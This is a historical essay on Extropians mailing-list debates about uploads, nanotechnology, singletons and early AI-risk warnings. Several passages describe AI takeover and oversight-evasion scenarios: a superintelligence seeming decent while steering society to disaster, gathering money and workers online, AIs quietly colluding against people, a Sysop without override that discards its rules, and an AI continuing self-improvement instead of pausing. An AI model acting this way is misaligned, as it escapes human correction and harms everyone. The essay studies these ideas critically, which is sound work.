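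He also thought refusal would become rarer with time, because uploads who accepted low wages and a hard life would multiply, and copies would inherit their attitudes more reliably than children inherit their parents'. Lenders would speed this up by seeking capable, easily satisfied candidates. In a post of 13 July 2000, Hanson wrote that "the meek may well inherit the earth", guessing that a company hoping to sell billions of copies would choose someone modest who would not complain and could accept being switched off.

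Broderick doubted in July 1998 that anyone could predict the outcome so confidently, since an upload might need an expensive supercomputer or only a machine the size of a grain of sand. Hanson answered that such details would determine the initial number and size of uploads, but that wages would fall to subsistence in every case. Hanson's conclusion holds if the population can grow faster than the wealth that supports it. A shortage of energy or factories would slow the fall in wages but not reverse it.

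Hanson expected bans on copying to fail without a world government, because some country would allow uploads, and even under a world government, people might copy themselves in secret. He argued that delay could make matters worse. Computers would keep improving, so the first uploads after a long delay would run faster and more cheaply, and copies of a few dozen people might fill almost every job. He therefore wanted to speed the technology up. His argument against delay assumes that governments would use the extra time badly, but they could also use it to spread the ownership of capital, which his own plan required.

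Bradbury asked who would own the hardware, and whether an upload would have human rights or be "a simple slave mind". Hanson replied that the first upload might be a cryonics patient, already legally dead, that most people did not believe machines could be conscious, and that a company with trillions of dollars at stake would find a way round the paperwork, though he conceded, "It might not be right." In the 1994 essay he had advised against treating uploads as property, because societies that segregate a group run a higher risk of revolt. But if companies choose people who would never revolt, owners no longer have that reason to treat uploads well.

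### Who would share the gains

Finney raised the best objection on 15 July 2000. Hanson had written that if uploads choose to copy themselves, they must prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, as parents prefer children to a life of leisure. Finney thought this did not follow. Each upload might prefer a world with a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to one with a million copies earning a thousand dollars each. But each upload decides only whether to make its own next copy, and the resulting fall in wages hurts all the others. The uploads can all act rationally and still produce a result that none of them wanted, while people who are not uploads benefit.

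Hanson replied within the hour that economists had a standard answer. A new competitor lowers the price that existing sellers receive, but buyers gain what the sellers lose, and the extra production is an additional gain. There would always be some redistribution that left "every creature, upload or not," better off.

His claim holds for the figures above. Total output is $100 million, so the 100 humans could keep the $10 million they had at the start, and the remaining $90 million would give each upload about $9,000, nearly twice what it costs to run. But the payments make copying more attractive. A new copy would add about $5,000 to output and receive $9,000, so the surplus would shrink with every copy unless somebody limited their number. Hanson's answer therefore depends on limits that he expected to fail. It also doesn't resolve Finney's complaint if nothing is redistributed, because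 the buyers' gains would not help the uploads.

In 1994 Hanson had recommended taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them, and giving the money to people who lost out. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Uploads earning only subsistence wages could not pay the tax, so some would disappear until wages rose enough to cover it, and capital owners would bear part of the cost. Taxing capital directly would be simpler. In the example, $4.5 million a year, a tenth of what the owners gained, would replace all the wages that the humans lost.

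### Whether such a life is worth living

In 1990 Hanson wrote that a poor upload would have most of its wealth tied up in its own body, would accept harsh and alien working conditions, and would live in fear of bankruptcy, which would mean having its mind erased. He still said he would probably make many copies of himself, even if most were poor, because he wanted to influence the distant future, and people with only a few rich copies would own less and less of the economy.

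The 1994 essay describes a more comfortable future. Some uploads might live in bodies 7 millimetres tall, move about 260 times as fast as people and glow in the air like Tinkerbell. Billions could share one high-rise building. Hanson thought evolution would remove luxuries that did not make uploads more productive, but that uploads would still be glad to be alive. He expected them to see the end of a recent copy as no worse than drinking too much at a party and forgetting it.

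That last attitude is the pattern view of identity, and Hanson's argument explains why it might become the dominant view without anyone proving it. Uploads who thought like Newstrom would turn down profitable risks, while those who thought like Clark or Finney would accept them and multiply. Their numbers would not be evidence that they were right. Similarly, if lenders select people who say that a hard life is worth living, nearly every upload will say so, and outsiders will learn little about how good the life is. But it would be presumptuous to tell billions of people who want to live that they are mistaken.

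### From the essay to the book

List members soon treated the essay as standard reading. When a newcomer reached the same conclusions in October 1997, Sandberg referred him to it, but noted that Hanson had not considered selling copies of parts of minds. Hanson later brought the idea to a wider public in IEEE Spectrum. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, he predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with tiny robot workers packed into skyscrapers by the billion.

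*The Age of Em* (2016) extends the argument to a whole society of emulated people, whom Hanson calls ems. He works out what cheap copying and low wages would mean for their work, cities, friendships and old age. The book also includes the short-lived copies whose notes he had mocked in 1998, now called "spurs", which do one task and then end or retire.

Many readers found the picture incredible. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes Caplan as saying that he usually reacts to an economist's new research with "Eh, maybe" and forgets it, but reacts to Hanson's with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years. The reviewer had reacted to Hanson's work the same way since about 2008. A cultural critic, in *Wetwares excerpt*, saw the 1994 essay's advice about mutual funds as a sign of how closely the anticipation of uploading was tied to the market.

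The assumption that AI would be slow has held up less well than the economics. In a talk about his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson said he had asked researchers with at least twenty years in the field how far it had come in that time. They usually said 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in all. AI has since advanced much faster than that, and nobody has emulated a human brain. But a program that did everything a contract lawyer does would be as easy to copy as an upload, and would push the lawyer's wage towards its own running cost in the same way. Hanson made much the same point in a 1994 footnote, recommending the same investments to readers who expected AI to come first.

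## Nanotechnology, arms races and rule by a single power

Hanson's forecast of copied workers assumed that many owners and many uploads would keep competing peacefully. Bostrom doubted that this would last once people had nanotechnology. On 18 August, Bostrom (1997) asked the list in *Hanson antiproliferation method?* what to do if an early form of nanotechnology could wipe out all intelligent life on Earth before any singularity. He suggested a world government and invited better ideas.

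He had heard people defend everyone's right to own a nuclear weapon. He answered that one bomb can kill more than a million people, and that more than one owner in a million would probably use theirs. If one in a million of the about 6 billion people then alive did so, they would set off 6,000 bombs and, at a million deaths each, kill 6 billion people.

Dan Clemmensen, another subscriber, replied that evening that governments can control nuclear weapons because making them takes large plants that are hard to hide. To control nanotechnology, he argued, a government would have to use nanotechnology to spy on its whole population, and he was not sure that even this would help. Two days later Bostrom proposed a reformed, democratic United Nations, a contentious idea on a list whose subscribers generally distrusted central authority. He said he would not mind if it wasted a few billion dollars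 a year, as long as it lowered the risk of annihilation.

### Accidents and attacks

Nanotechnology could kill everyone by accident or on purpose. Machines that copy themselves could escape and turn living things into more machines, a disaster usually called grey goo. Somebody could also design such machines as weapons of war.

Bostrom thought builders could prevent accidental goo by designing each machine so that even one copying error would almost always stop it from working, which would keep new strains from evolving. Yudkowsky (1997), in *NANO*, a post of 3 September, also called accidental goo a fairly mild danger. He argued that blindly evolving replicators would lose to weapons designed by an intelligent enemy, so anyone prepared for the weapons would be prepared for the accident.

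Bostrom's precaution works only if every builder takes it. In January 1999 Leitl wrote that a military replicator needs only to multiply by converting organic matter, and that the rest would evolve. An army that let its weapons mutate would soon lose control of them.

Members also disagreed about how fast replicators could spread. Sandberg argued that living things are the planet's main store of high-energy chemicals, that machines eating rock would grow slowly, and that sunlight supplies at most about 1,000 watts per square metre. Brown concluded from similar limits that goo would grow little faster than ordinary microbes, and that defenders could mass-produce their own machines with electricity from the grid. Leitl asked what the grid ran on: "Magical fairy-dust?" Robert Freitas described his *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) as a first attempt to quantify these risks.

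### Immune systems, space colonies and a walled-off world

Sandberg wanted defences modelled on the body, with an outer skin and an internal immune system. He thought this feasible but unlikely to be perfect. Bostrom answered that a local system would have no chance against goo designed as a weapon, and that only an infallible global one would work. Yudkowsky compared the problem to a battle between an island and the sea. He argued that whoever holds the surrounding territory has far more material to turn into weapons, so the island loses, whether it is a city surrounded by goo or a speck of goo surrounded by defenders.

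Yudkowsky's own solution was to evacuate Earth. In a post of 28 August he imagined that someone such as Drexler gets nanotechnology first in a hidden laboratory. Drexler disables all nuclear weapons without asking anyone and announces what he has. He then lifts whole cities into orbit round the Sun, at least 100,000 miles apart, so that goo would have too little material to become a sea. Finally he gives the technology to everybody and abdicates. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the evacuation would need dictatorial powers, that one colony might be able to destroy a thousand others in a first strike, and that one man could hardly do all the design work, but he did not mention that Drexler might not abdicate.

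Finney doubted that anybody would carry out such schemes. On 2 September 1997 he wrote that most people with the power to destroy the world would not use it, and that the first laboratories would probably start work on countermeasures almost at once. But he agreed that the world would be destroyed if everyone had that power, so he was confident only about the early years, when a few groups controlled the technology.

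### Why nanotechnology was a reason to hurry AI

In December 1998 Yudkowsky explained why he wanted AI so soon: "Primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." Brown quoted the passage on 7 December. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnological goo to kill everyone within a few years if nuclear war did not come first, and he thought that slowing the research would only put the technology in Saddam Hussein's hands instead of Zyvex's. On this reasoning, a superintelligence is worth building even if it is unsafe, as long as it is safer than the arms race it would prevent.

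Against Yudkowsky's rule that delay always does harm, Bostrom held that it depended on the circumstances, for example on how far nanotechnology had advanced. A simple calculation shows what separated them. Let p be the chance that an AI built now turns out well, g the amount that a year of preparation would add to p, and h the chance that some other disaster kills everyone during that year. Waiting is better when

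(1 − h) × (p + g) > p

If p, the chance that superintelligence goes well, is 30 per cent and h, the risk of another catastrophe during a year's delay, is 1 per cent, a year's work has to add only about 0.3 percentage points to p to justify the delay. If nanotechnological war is close and h is 20 per cent, the work has to add 7.5 points. The state of other technologies can therefore decide whether delay is worthwhile, as Bostrom thought. Yudkowsky's rule is right only if g, the amount a year's work adds to p, is zero, and in 1998 he more or less believed that it was. With hindsight, the part of h that came from nanotechnology was zero.

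By March 2000 he thought careful design could help, and he had a better argument. He said that a group that kept AI in reserve for an emergency might have to start it untested with missiles on the way, or might find that a ban on self-improving programs had stopped the work. That is a reason to begin research early, but not to switch the AI on early.

### Whether the first power would take over

On 3 September, after two weeks of argument, Bostrom (1997), in *Goo prophylaxis*, offered four points as a near-consensus:

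1. If research continues, somebody will eventually develop nanotechnology.
2. An immune system would have to be global to work.
3. Without one, if everybody could make nanotechnological machines, all life on Earth would soon die out.
4. A power without ethical motives would gain more than it lost by eliminating its competitors or preventing them from arising, if it could.

Sandberg rejected the second and third points the same day, and Carl Feynman thought that several overlapping immune systems would be enough. Bostrom revised the list to allow for this.

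The fourth point mattered most for what followed. Replicators turn a small lead into an enormous one. If two rivals' machines double in number every hour and one rival starts a day earlier, the leader has 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many machines until it runs short of material or energy. Bostrom added that the stronger side could easily repair any damage it suffered in the war.

Mark Grant answered with two invented messages from the Extropians lists of parallel universes. In one, written in 1937, somebody argues that the first nuclear power will probably rule the world. In the other, written in 1337, somebody says the same about gunpowder. Grant held that a balance of power soon forms whenever several groups can develop a technology. Yudkowsky replied that gunpowder cannot subdue an enemy within days, and that nuclear weapons could have, but nobody used them that way.

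*Goo prophylaxis* (Feynman, 1997) argued that nobody could gain a sudden lead in nanotechnology. Weak machines would have to build slightly stronger ones, progressing from materials like nylon through Kevlar, quartz and sapphire to diamond, and each step would take thousands of "genius-years". Nobody could do all that work alone and in secret, so by the time anyone had diamond weapons, the world would have years of experience of fighting with weaker ones. Yudkowsky came to accept that development would start gradually, but this did not reassure him. In January 1999 he wrote that primitive nanotechnology would bring unstable competition and "wars fought with half-baked weapons", while a sudden leap to the finished technology would let the winner take over without much fuss.

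Finney gave a real example of a temporary monopoly. After 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it did not attack the Soviet Union. He thought the world was better for it, since a conquering America might have become a tyranny. Bostrom was unsure, and pointed out that the mathematician John von Neumann and the philosopher Bertrand Russell had favoured a strike. The case shows that a power can decline to use an advantage. This is consistent with Bostrom's fourth point, which is about what a power without ethical motives would gain, not what any real government will do.

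### The singleton thesis

Bostrom developed this argument into a more general idea, the singleton. In September 1998 he defined it as a power with no external competition, so only physical nature and its own standards constrain it. His singleton thesis was that a permanent singleton would form in the not too distant future.

On 22 November Bostrom explained that a singleton could contain many independent minds and could even have the goal of letting people pursue their own aims without coercion. It would exclude global waste, such as the race to colonise space that Hanson had modelled, in which competitors use up resources to get ahead of one another. Hanson's model assumed that some of humanity's descendants would expand, with varying strategies. Clemmensen had already objected that a single superintelligence might behave quite differently.

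Peter McCluskey suggested the name "Noncoercive world government" and thought its odd sound reflected how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's wishes. Bostrom replied that if people were uploads, a singleton could make it physically impossible for them to injure or rob each other. Nobody in that world would need to punish violence, but someone would first have to decide what counts as harm, and the inhabitants could not appeal that decision to anyone outside.

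The definition is broad, which makes the thesis easier to believe but less informative, since a peaceful federation and a murderous machine would both confirm it. Bostrom admitted that he was still looking for "a really good definition". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) narrowed the term to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can block any threat to its supremacy. He had said in 1998 that the question mattered in practice because human choices before the singularity might determine which kind of world followed it.

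### Brown's case for many near-equals

Brown did not want any single power to rule. Yudkowsky had written that he might trust himself, Mitchell Porter or the science-fiction writer Greg Egan, and that he would trust an AI more than any of them. Brown answered, "I don't trust any single being with unlimited power." He thought people were more likely to come through the singularity reasonably well if a large community of near-equals brought it about, because its members would restrain one another.

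He also thought such a community was possible, because nobody would get far ahead. Even a fairly specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so nanotechnology would advance in "baby steps". The next day Brown applied the same idea to AI. Programmers would first build a tool that writes code, sell it to fund further research, and then extend it one field at a time, choosing each improvement themselves instead of letting the program redesign itself. For perhaps a decade, everyone with a copy would have some of the advantages of AI. He hoped people could then connect parts of it to their brains before anyone built a sentient version.

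Restraint of this kind works when an aggressor has to fear the others. It fails if one member can kill all the rest before they respond, and then every additional member makes things worse, as in Bostrom's example of private nuclear weapons. In 1997 Yudkowsky guessed that three or four nanotechnological powers might be about as stable as the nuclear powers, but that more than a hundred would mean doom. A week later he called even five governments unstable. He didn't derive either limit, so they show only that he thought more powers meant more danger. Brown's plan also depends on its slow pace lasting. If one group let its copy improve itself freely, the near-equality could end within the decade he was counting on.

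### The Sysop as a peace treaty

The Sysop that Yudkowsky proposed to den Otter in March 2000 was a singleton too. Yudkowsky imagined a thousand people uploading and moving into space. If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage, all of them are safe, but he thought the history of weapons made this extremely unlikely. If attack is stronger, they fight until one mind owns everything. He thought extra matter adds less and less fun, so each of them should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of winning it all.

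They therefore need a treaty and somebody to enforce it. Yudkowsky ruled out human judges and committees because uploaded humans could not prove to each other that they were trustworthy. He wanted an AI to divide resources equally and control access to the physical world. People would act on that world through an API, the set of requests that one program lets others make of it, and this API would not include requests to harm a neighbour. "Offense may win over defense in physical reality, but not in software," he wrote. He expected den Otter's group to need a Sysop eventually, so he thought it might as well support one from the start.

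Bostrom had described something similar on 25 August 1997 under the name "Safe Libertarian Future". In it, everyone uploads into a virtual world whose physics rules out mass murder, and one robot remains outside, hardwired to do only what a majority of the uploads has approved. Grant objected that a passing alien could smash it with a rock, so the collective would have to control everything around it to be safe. The Sysop has the same problem, because software rules bind only those who live inside the software, and the machine running it still has to defeat every physical attack. The treaty is safe only if the Sysop already has the supremacy that the uploads would otherwise have fought over.

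Unlike Bostrom's robot, which takes orders from voters and makes no judgements of its own, the Sysop would be a superintelligence. Den Otter came to think that some kind of Sysop might work as a temporary measure, and that the main question was how intelligent it should be. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could build a dumb one, because an AI intelligent enough to be useful would see that it had to improve itself further.

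### Who monitors the Sysop?

Den Otter asked exactly that. Yudkowsky replied that he had considered an override for the programmers, but believed the public anxiety it would cause was worse than the danger of not having one. He said the programmers would "just have to get it right the first time", by which he meant a design that could tolerate flaws. He did not estimate the size of either harm.

Den Otter also asked members to imagine a government that put a chip in everyone to monitor and correct their behaviour, so that nobody could intentionally hurt anyone else. He guessed that most of them would be outraged, and asked why the same system should be acceptable if a superintelligence ran it. Yudkowsky answered that the chip was unacceptable because humans would run it, and humans evolved to be corruptible and have a terrible record with such power. He said an all-knowing AI was no more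 likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. Den Otter replied that nobody knew what forces would act on a mind at that level, and that corruption might explain why we see no superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. Yudkowsky thought an AI was as likely to come to believe it was a chicken as to become corrupt.

Yudkowsky was right that greed, vanity and favouritism towards family have an evolutionary history, and that a machine written from scratch need not share them. (Developers now train the most capable AI systems on vast amounts of human writing, so a system could pick up human habits without having evolved.) But a ruler can do enormous harm without being corrupt. Bostrom's fourth point from 1997 does not mention instincts. Removing rivals benefits any power that has goals and no ethical reason to hold back, and Yudkowsky conceded that survival might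 be useful for almost any goal. He argued that a Sysop built to protect humans could never sensibly destroy them to protect them. That is true as long as protecting them remains its goal, but at the start of the same message he had called the motives of an AI a coin flip.

He went further on 15 March, claiming that an AI has no point of view and is as likely to favour den Otter, or some quark, as itself. Such an AI would not be selfish, but it would also have no reason to care about people. A ruler that cares no more about people than about quarks would be at least as dangerous as a selfish one, and den Otter could not even bargain with it.

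Yudkowsky's answer about corruption also did not address consent. Den Otter had called the chip a violation of fundamental rights, which it would be even if it never malfunctioned. Yudkowsky's better reply was that life under a Sysop would feel no less free than life as a lone Power, except to someone who wanted to violate the rights of others. The Sysop would leave people's wishes alone and refuse only certain actions, whereas the chip would correct the person. The difference is smaller for an upload, because the Sysop would control the hardware his mind runs on.

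Den Otter suggested a compromise in which the machines would bring everyone to about the same level and then shut themselves down. Yudkowsky had considered something similar, a seed AI that would pause and give humanity a few thousand subjective millennia to enjoy itself. He rejected the idea because an AI unsure whether pausing was right would conclude, correctly in his view, that a little more self-improvement would settle the question. The rules he proposed for the Sysop, which would enforce the treaty on the uploads, were likewise only "suggestions" that would hold unless the AI discovered better motives, so it could decide at any time that the treaty no longer applied.

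## How warnings were received among optimists

When den Otter and Yudkowsky argued about the Sysop in March 2000, both assumed that a superintelligence might kill everyone. In August 1996 another subscriber, David Musick, had said he expected advanced machines to displace existing forms of life. He called this "a good thing", arguing that people are all for the survival of the fittest when they are the fittest. Peter Voss, who later founded a2i2, objected on 25 August in *Controlling AI* (Voss, 1996), replying, "I'll die trying!" He valued AI only so far as it expanded his own life and the lives of people dear to him.

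This is the earliest clear warning known from the public archive. The archive begins only that summer, so members may have given earlier warnings in the private years.

### The first argument, August and September 1996

Voss proposed that people make breakthroughs in philosophy, ethics and psychology before AI outsmarts them, so that they know which purposes to give it, and that they build AI first as an extension of their own minds. He did not want to leave AI's design to random evolution, but he added in brackets that he was "definitely not a statist".

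Max More supported Voss the next day. When Stephen de Vries asked whether Voss would rather live on through his genes or through ideas embodied in the organism that replaces humanity, More answered for himself, "NEITHER!" He wanted AI researchers to give their systems values that would make them less likely to destroy people, though he preferred to support systems that augmented human intelligence. He expected companies to pay mostly for specialised programs, such as air traffic control, but thought somebody would eventually combine the parts just to show it was possible. In another message, More warned that superintelligences in the computer networks could have "massive extortionary power" before they had good robots.

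Hanson thought More attributed too much to values. Hanson wrote that deterrence and mutual dependence, not the value Americans place on Mexican lives, usually keep the United States from war with Mexico. In Hanson's view, AIs that owned property and had allies would have similar reasons to behave, though people should fear AIs that do their jobs for less. Voss objected that institutions themselves rest on values. By 30 August Hanson had written that, in the worst case for an AI, "we would hunt it down and kill it".

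On 3 September Bostrom argued that this would work only against a moderately intelligent machine. Bostrom wrote that one thinking a million times faster than a brain could appear perfectly decent while steering society towards disaster with suggestions that seemed reasonable. If it was malicious and had no equal, it could probably annihilate humanity within decades. Hanson conceded the same day that people would be at the mercy of a single mean super-AI far ahead of the rest of the world, but he expected AIs to stay close enough in ability to police each other.

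Bostrom then criticised the idea of policing. He wrote on 4 September that the other AIs would in effect be descendants of the first and might inherit its values, so they might quietly agree to get rid of people. He saw three ways the first AI could turn out bad: a programming mistake, a bad group of builders, or a moral truth that favours annihilation. About the last he asked, "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?" Two years later he argued, against Yudkowsky, for a guarantee of human survival.

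On 30 August Clemmensen described how a superintelligence on the Internet could destroy humanity without malice. It obtains valid credit card numbers, hires people by letter and telephone, and has its own automated tools within weeks. It then gathers all the mass in the solar system to compute faster, and humanity dies as a "trivial side effect". The next day he added that almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence, so a machine would seek more of it whatever its goal. Alignment researchers now call this kind of argument instrumental convergence. Clemmensen still wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, because he thought it was the fastest route to nanotechnology and uploading, and he predicted the singularity within ten years. As a safeguard, he hoped the machine would develop a morality that includes preserving humanity.

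Some members expected intelligence to make a machine more cooperative. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, argued that any wish to destroy civilisation would interfere with so many of the machine's other projects that they would restrain it, much as most people restrain a taste for violence that would lose them money and friends. He wondered whether he was "being an ostrich" and asked for counterarguments. Within a day, Clemmensen replied by describing a machine whose many goals all require more computing power. Forste's argument works only if people are useful to the machine's other projects, but they would be less useful to Clemmensen's machine than the computers it could build from their atoms.

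Others wanted machines to care about people. Sandberg thought values might be hard to write in code and liked the science-fiction writer David Brin's idea of raising AIs like children. In *controlling AI* (1996), a subscriber proposed building AIs' motivation around love for humans, and expected a loving AI to design successors that loved humans too. Bostrom later defended the stability of goals on much the same grounds. The subscriber did not explain how to program love.

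Musick himself became uneasy. On 18 November Musick (1996), in *Transforming Ourselves*, answered Lyle Burkhead, who thought intelligent machines no more threatening than a business, which he also considered more intelligent than himself. Musick agreed that machines would be a great benefit at first, but argued that they would later regard humans as a waste of matter and energy, and worry no more about destroying them than builders do about bacteria in the soil. "I hate to be a doomsayer," he wrote, and asked somebody to convince him that he was wrong. Forste suggested that advanced beings might use people as people use calculators. Four days later Musick thought this more likely if humans had direct links to computers, but believed it would protect people only until the machines had a better calculator.

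### Later warnings

The warnings continued, and Eugene Leitl gave some of the bluntest.

| Date | Who | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 1998 | Hughes | Future life may descend from "criminals" who make Hitler and Stalin look like "silly sand box bullies" |
| By 25 March 1999 | Yudkowsky | Humanity has at most a 30 per cent chance, and without transhuman intelligence very soon "we're dead meat" |
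| 18 March 2000 | den Otter | By building AI "we are inviting aliens to our planet", and superintelligent ones |
| By 7 January 2001 | Leitl | On whether a superintelligence should wipe out humanity: "I don't see a single reason why it shouldn't" |
| By 30 April 2001 | Leitl | Any powerful, fast-growing AIs with agendas of their own are dangerous: "I do not care what the AIs want" |
| 1 May 2001 | Leitl | AI may emerge explosively, perhaps "in a catastrophic fashion" |

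Leitl expected an explosion because he believed hardware improves much faster than people's ability to write software for it, leaving a growing share of its capacity unused. A program better than people at writing software could use that spare capacity at once, without waiting for new machines. Bostrom's 2003 paper describing the paperclip maker belongs at the end of this sequence, though he wrote it for an academic audience.

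### What came back

On 26 March 1999, Brown argued that if self-improvement is easy, a Power would not care about its supply of atoms. If it is hard, he reasoned, no single Power would arise, and different kinds of mind would improve together as a society. He concluded that faster progress is better in both cases. He left out the cases in between, in which a machine can overpower everyone but still has a use for matter. After Bostrom objected, Brown replied that a machine would invent its own ethics long before it became superintelligent, but he could not know that those ethics would protect people.

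Leitl stated most clearly that nobody could change the outcome. When Hughes asked whether anyone saw the future differently, Leitl answered on 26 February 1998 that a more benign singularity "may well be a dream", that the list probably could not make a major difference, and that Hughes should "lay back, and think of England". He argued that the outcome was unpredictable, but that is a poor reason to give up, because someone who cannot predict the outcome also cannot know that effort is useless. He added "Please prove me wrong", and by May 2001 he had dropped his advice and wanted to "reduce the vulnerability".

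Some members who thought control would be slavery or tyranny were worried about the machines, and others about people. Hanson's remark of 26 August 1996 that people had little to fear from AIs "who are not enslaved" concerned the machines, as did Brown's later charge of mind control. Bostrom's answer was to choose what an AI wants instead of restraining it. Den Otter was worried about people, and on 18 March 2000 he compared life under a Sysop to carrying a "partial prison around in your head", like the criminal in *A Clockwork Orange* whom the state conditions against violence. Yudkowsky had said it would not feel like a prison, but den Otter also worried about safety, because nobody can keep a distance from an enemy that shares his body.

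The hope that AIs would police each other, which Hanson had begun with in 1996, kept coming up. Den Otter proposed building three to ten Sysops and carrying out only the commands that most of them approved, as airliners do with their main computers. In January 2001 J. R. Molloy told Leitl that several superintelligences could monitor one that had gone mad. Such voting protects passengers when one computer breaks down, but computers that share a design mistake can all vote for the wrong command. Bostrom had made essentially this point in September 1996, but neither Molloy nor den Otter addressed it.

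Brown also argued from ageing, writing on 26 March 1999 that people would die during any delay in reaching "practical immortality". Bostrom's reply the next day dealt only with the atoms. About 50 million people died each year in the late 1990s, a little under 1 per cent of the 6 billion alive. Even if a superintelligence would have saved all of them, a rough calculation suggests that a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted future people too, and concluded that on a utilitarian view a reduction of one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

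Yudkowsky accepted the danger and treated it as a reason to hurry. In March 2000 he told den Otter that there was "a significant chance" that AIs would wipe people out, but that confronting this risk sooner left less time for something else to wipe them out. Bostrom had already objected that preparation could improve the odds.

In September 1996 Sandberg mocked the idea of a workstation at MIT transcending overnight. He argued that a succession of gradually better minds would reveal the dangers in time, unless growth was very fast and uncontrolled. In March 1999 he questioned the evidence for the whole scenario, asking whether members had checked these ideas against reality. Nobody could have, but his own reassurance depended on growth not being very fast and uncontrolled, which nobody could have checked either.

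### How concern became respectable

The early warners took care not to sound like enemies of progress. Voss distanced himself from the state and Musick apologised for his gloom. This was prudent, because Extropians, as Goertzel described them, thought governments were holding research back. The warners also proposed remedies that Extropians already approved of, such as better design and self-improvement, and none of them asked for a ban. Extropians who wanted to live for ever had an obvious interest in not being killed by a machine. Max More could therefore endorse Voss without contradicting his own advice to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism".

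Attention from outside the list probably helped the warnings gain acceptance. On 12 March 2000 Yudkowsky quoted den Otter's remark that a more realistic vision of the future was "slowly but steadily entering the mainstream". Den Otter may have been thinking of Bill Joy's essay for *Wired*, which newspapers were reporting on that week. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans extinct.

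By 2001 a worried member could also point to work on the problem. When Leitl wrote that he did not care what the AIs wanted, Yudkowsky answered with three links to the Singularity Institute's documents on Friendly AI. The links were unlikely to satisfy Leitl, who had asked whether his opponents were "just generically unreasonable". But the question had shifted from whether an AI might be dangerous to whether a particular design would prevent the danger.

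### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

On 7 September 1998 Yudkowsky was still confident that the Powers would be ethical, but he was no longer sure that this would save anyone. He had previously thought that the Powers would erase humans only if humans threatened them. Now he accepted that "simple efficiency may require it", and that his reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and everyone else. He presented this as intellectual honesty, since one must be able to accept every possibility before choosing between them.

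After the arguments of December 1998, Eliezer Yudkowsky still thought that nobody could choose the outcome. In March 1999 he called the treatment people could expect from the Powers a "fifty-fifty coinflip". His position first changed substantially in his message of 12 March 2000, which proposed the Sysop. He now wanted to design for the protection of humans, but only as a fallback in case there was no objective morality, and he saw a significant chance that "God knows what" would override the AI's instructions. Six days later den Otter quoted him as saying that he had let go of several prejudices, including a wish for a dramatic singularity in which he could play the hero.

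*Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky's long 2001 technical document, made an AI's goals its main subject. It describes an AI that treats its goals as imperfect approximations of what its programmers meant, so that it will accept corrections. As in the Interim Goal System, the AI would be uncertain about its goals, but it would look to human intentions to correct them.

By 29 December 2004 Yudkowsky had given up most of his earlier position. Writing to Justin Corwin on SL4, his own mailing list, he said that somebody had to build a Friendly AI before somebody else put together a self-improving program that "goes FOOM", or suddenly runs away. He considered the second task easier. In 1998 he had wanted speed because he thought that programmers could not improve on what a superintelligence would find for itself. Now he saw the fastest builders as the danger, because they could succeed without understanding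 why their programs worked. He also rejected his old claim that a superintelligence is beyond all prediction, which he said dated from when intelligence was "a sacred mystery to me". He argued that anyone who starts a Friendly AI must have predicted something about its effects.

Yudkowsky blamed his belief in "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" on his childhood, when his parents and others kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought this was untrue of humans, and defending himself against it set him up for his later mistake about AIs. He said he would have made the mistake even if people on the Extropians list had not "bugged" him. This is his own recollection from several years later, and nobody else can check it. But the archive does show that Bostrom and Fabulich told him in December 1998 that a superintelligence might know what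 is right without caring.

Popular accounts make Yudkowsky's change of mind too sudden. In *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, one speaker says that Yudkowsky "suddenly realized" his mistake, and the narrator describes him as promoting AI around 2001 and 2002, when he was already publishing on how to make it safe. Yudkowsky's *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) agrees better with the archive. In it, he says that in 2001 he was shifting gradually and repairing his plans without ever saying outright that he had been wrong.

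### How More's optimism developed

Max More's views changed much less because he had never expected a superintelligence to be benevolent by nature. In the podcast he recalled thinking early on about AI as a possible competitor and about integrating with it, and his messages from August 1996 support this. He mainly changed how he justified his optimism. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) described practical optimism as "proaction", an active attitude he contrasted with both blind faith and pessimism.

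In 2004 he turned this into the Proactionary Principle, after an online conference of the Extropy Institute. The principle is based on the value of people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should judge the risks by the available science instead of popular fears, count the benefits that the restriction would prevent, and choose measures in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. For example, a regulator considering a ban on a drug because of its side effects would have to count the patients the drug would cure.

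More's principle works well when people can try something, see the damage and correct it. A superintelligence that killed everyone would leave no one to learn from the mistake, and before it exists there may be little science by which to judge it. A person who took Bostrom's estimates seriously could still use the principle's demand for proportion to defend strict limits on AI, because even a small chance of extinction multiplied by everyone alive is a very large expected harm. The two men differed more in their assumptions. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom writes that transhumanism "does not entail technological optimism" and names the extinction of intelligent life among the possible results of misuse. More kept optimism as a principle and treated dangers as costs to weigh against benefits.

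### Whether the list produced the concern

The worry predated its appearance on the list. *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in the magazine of Canada's AI association, opened with the question of how people could control a machine much more intelligent than themselves. Two years later, Vinge wrote in his essay that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Muehlhauser (2012), who compiled a timeline of such ideas up to 1993, concluded that they had developed gradually as they passed from person to person. Fiction also spread them. The 1991 article and Sandberg's message of August 1996 both refer to *The Forbin Project*, a film about a defence computer that takes over the world, and More recommended Peter James's novel *Host* to "the AI-at-any-cost folks".

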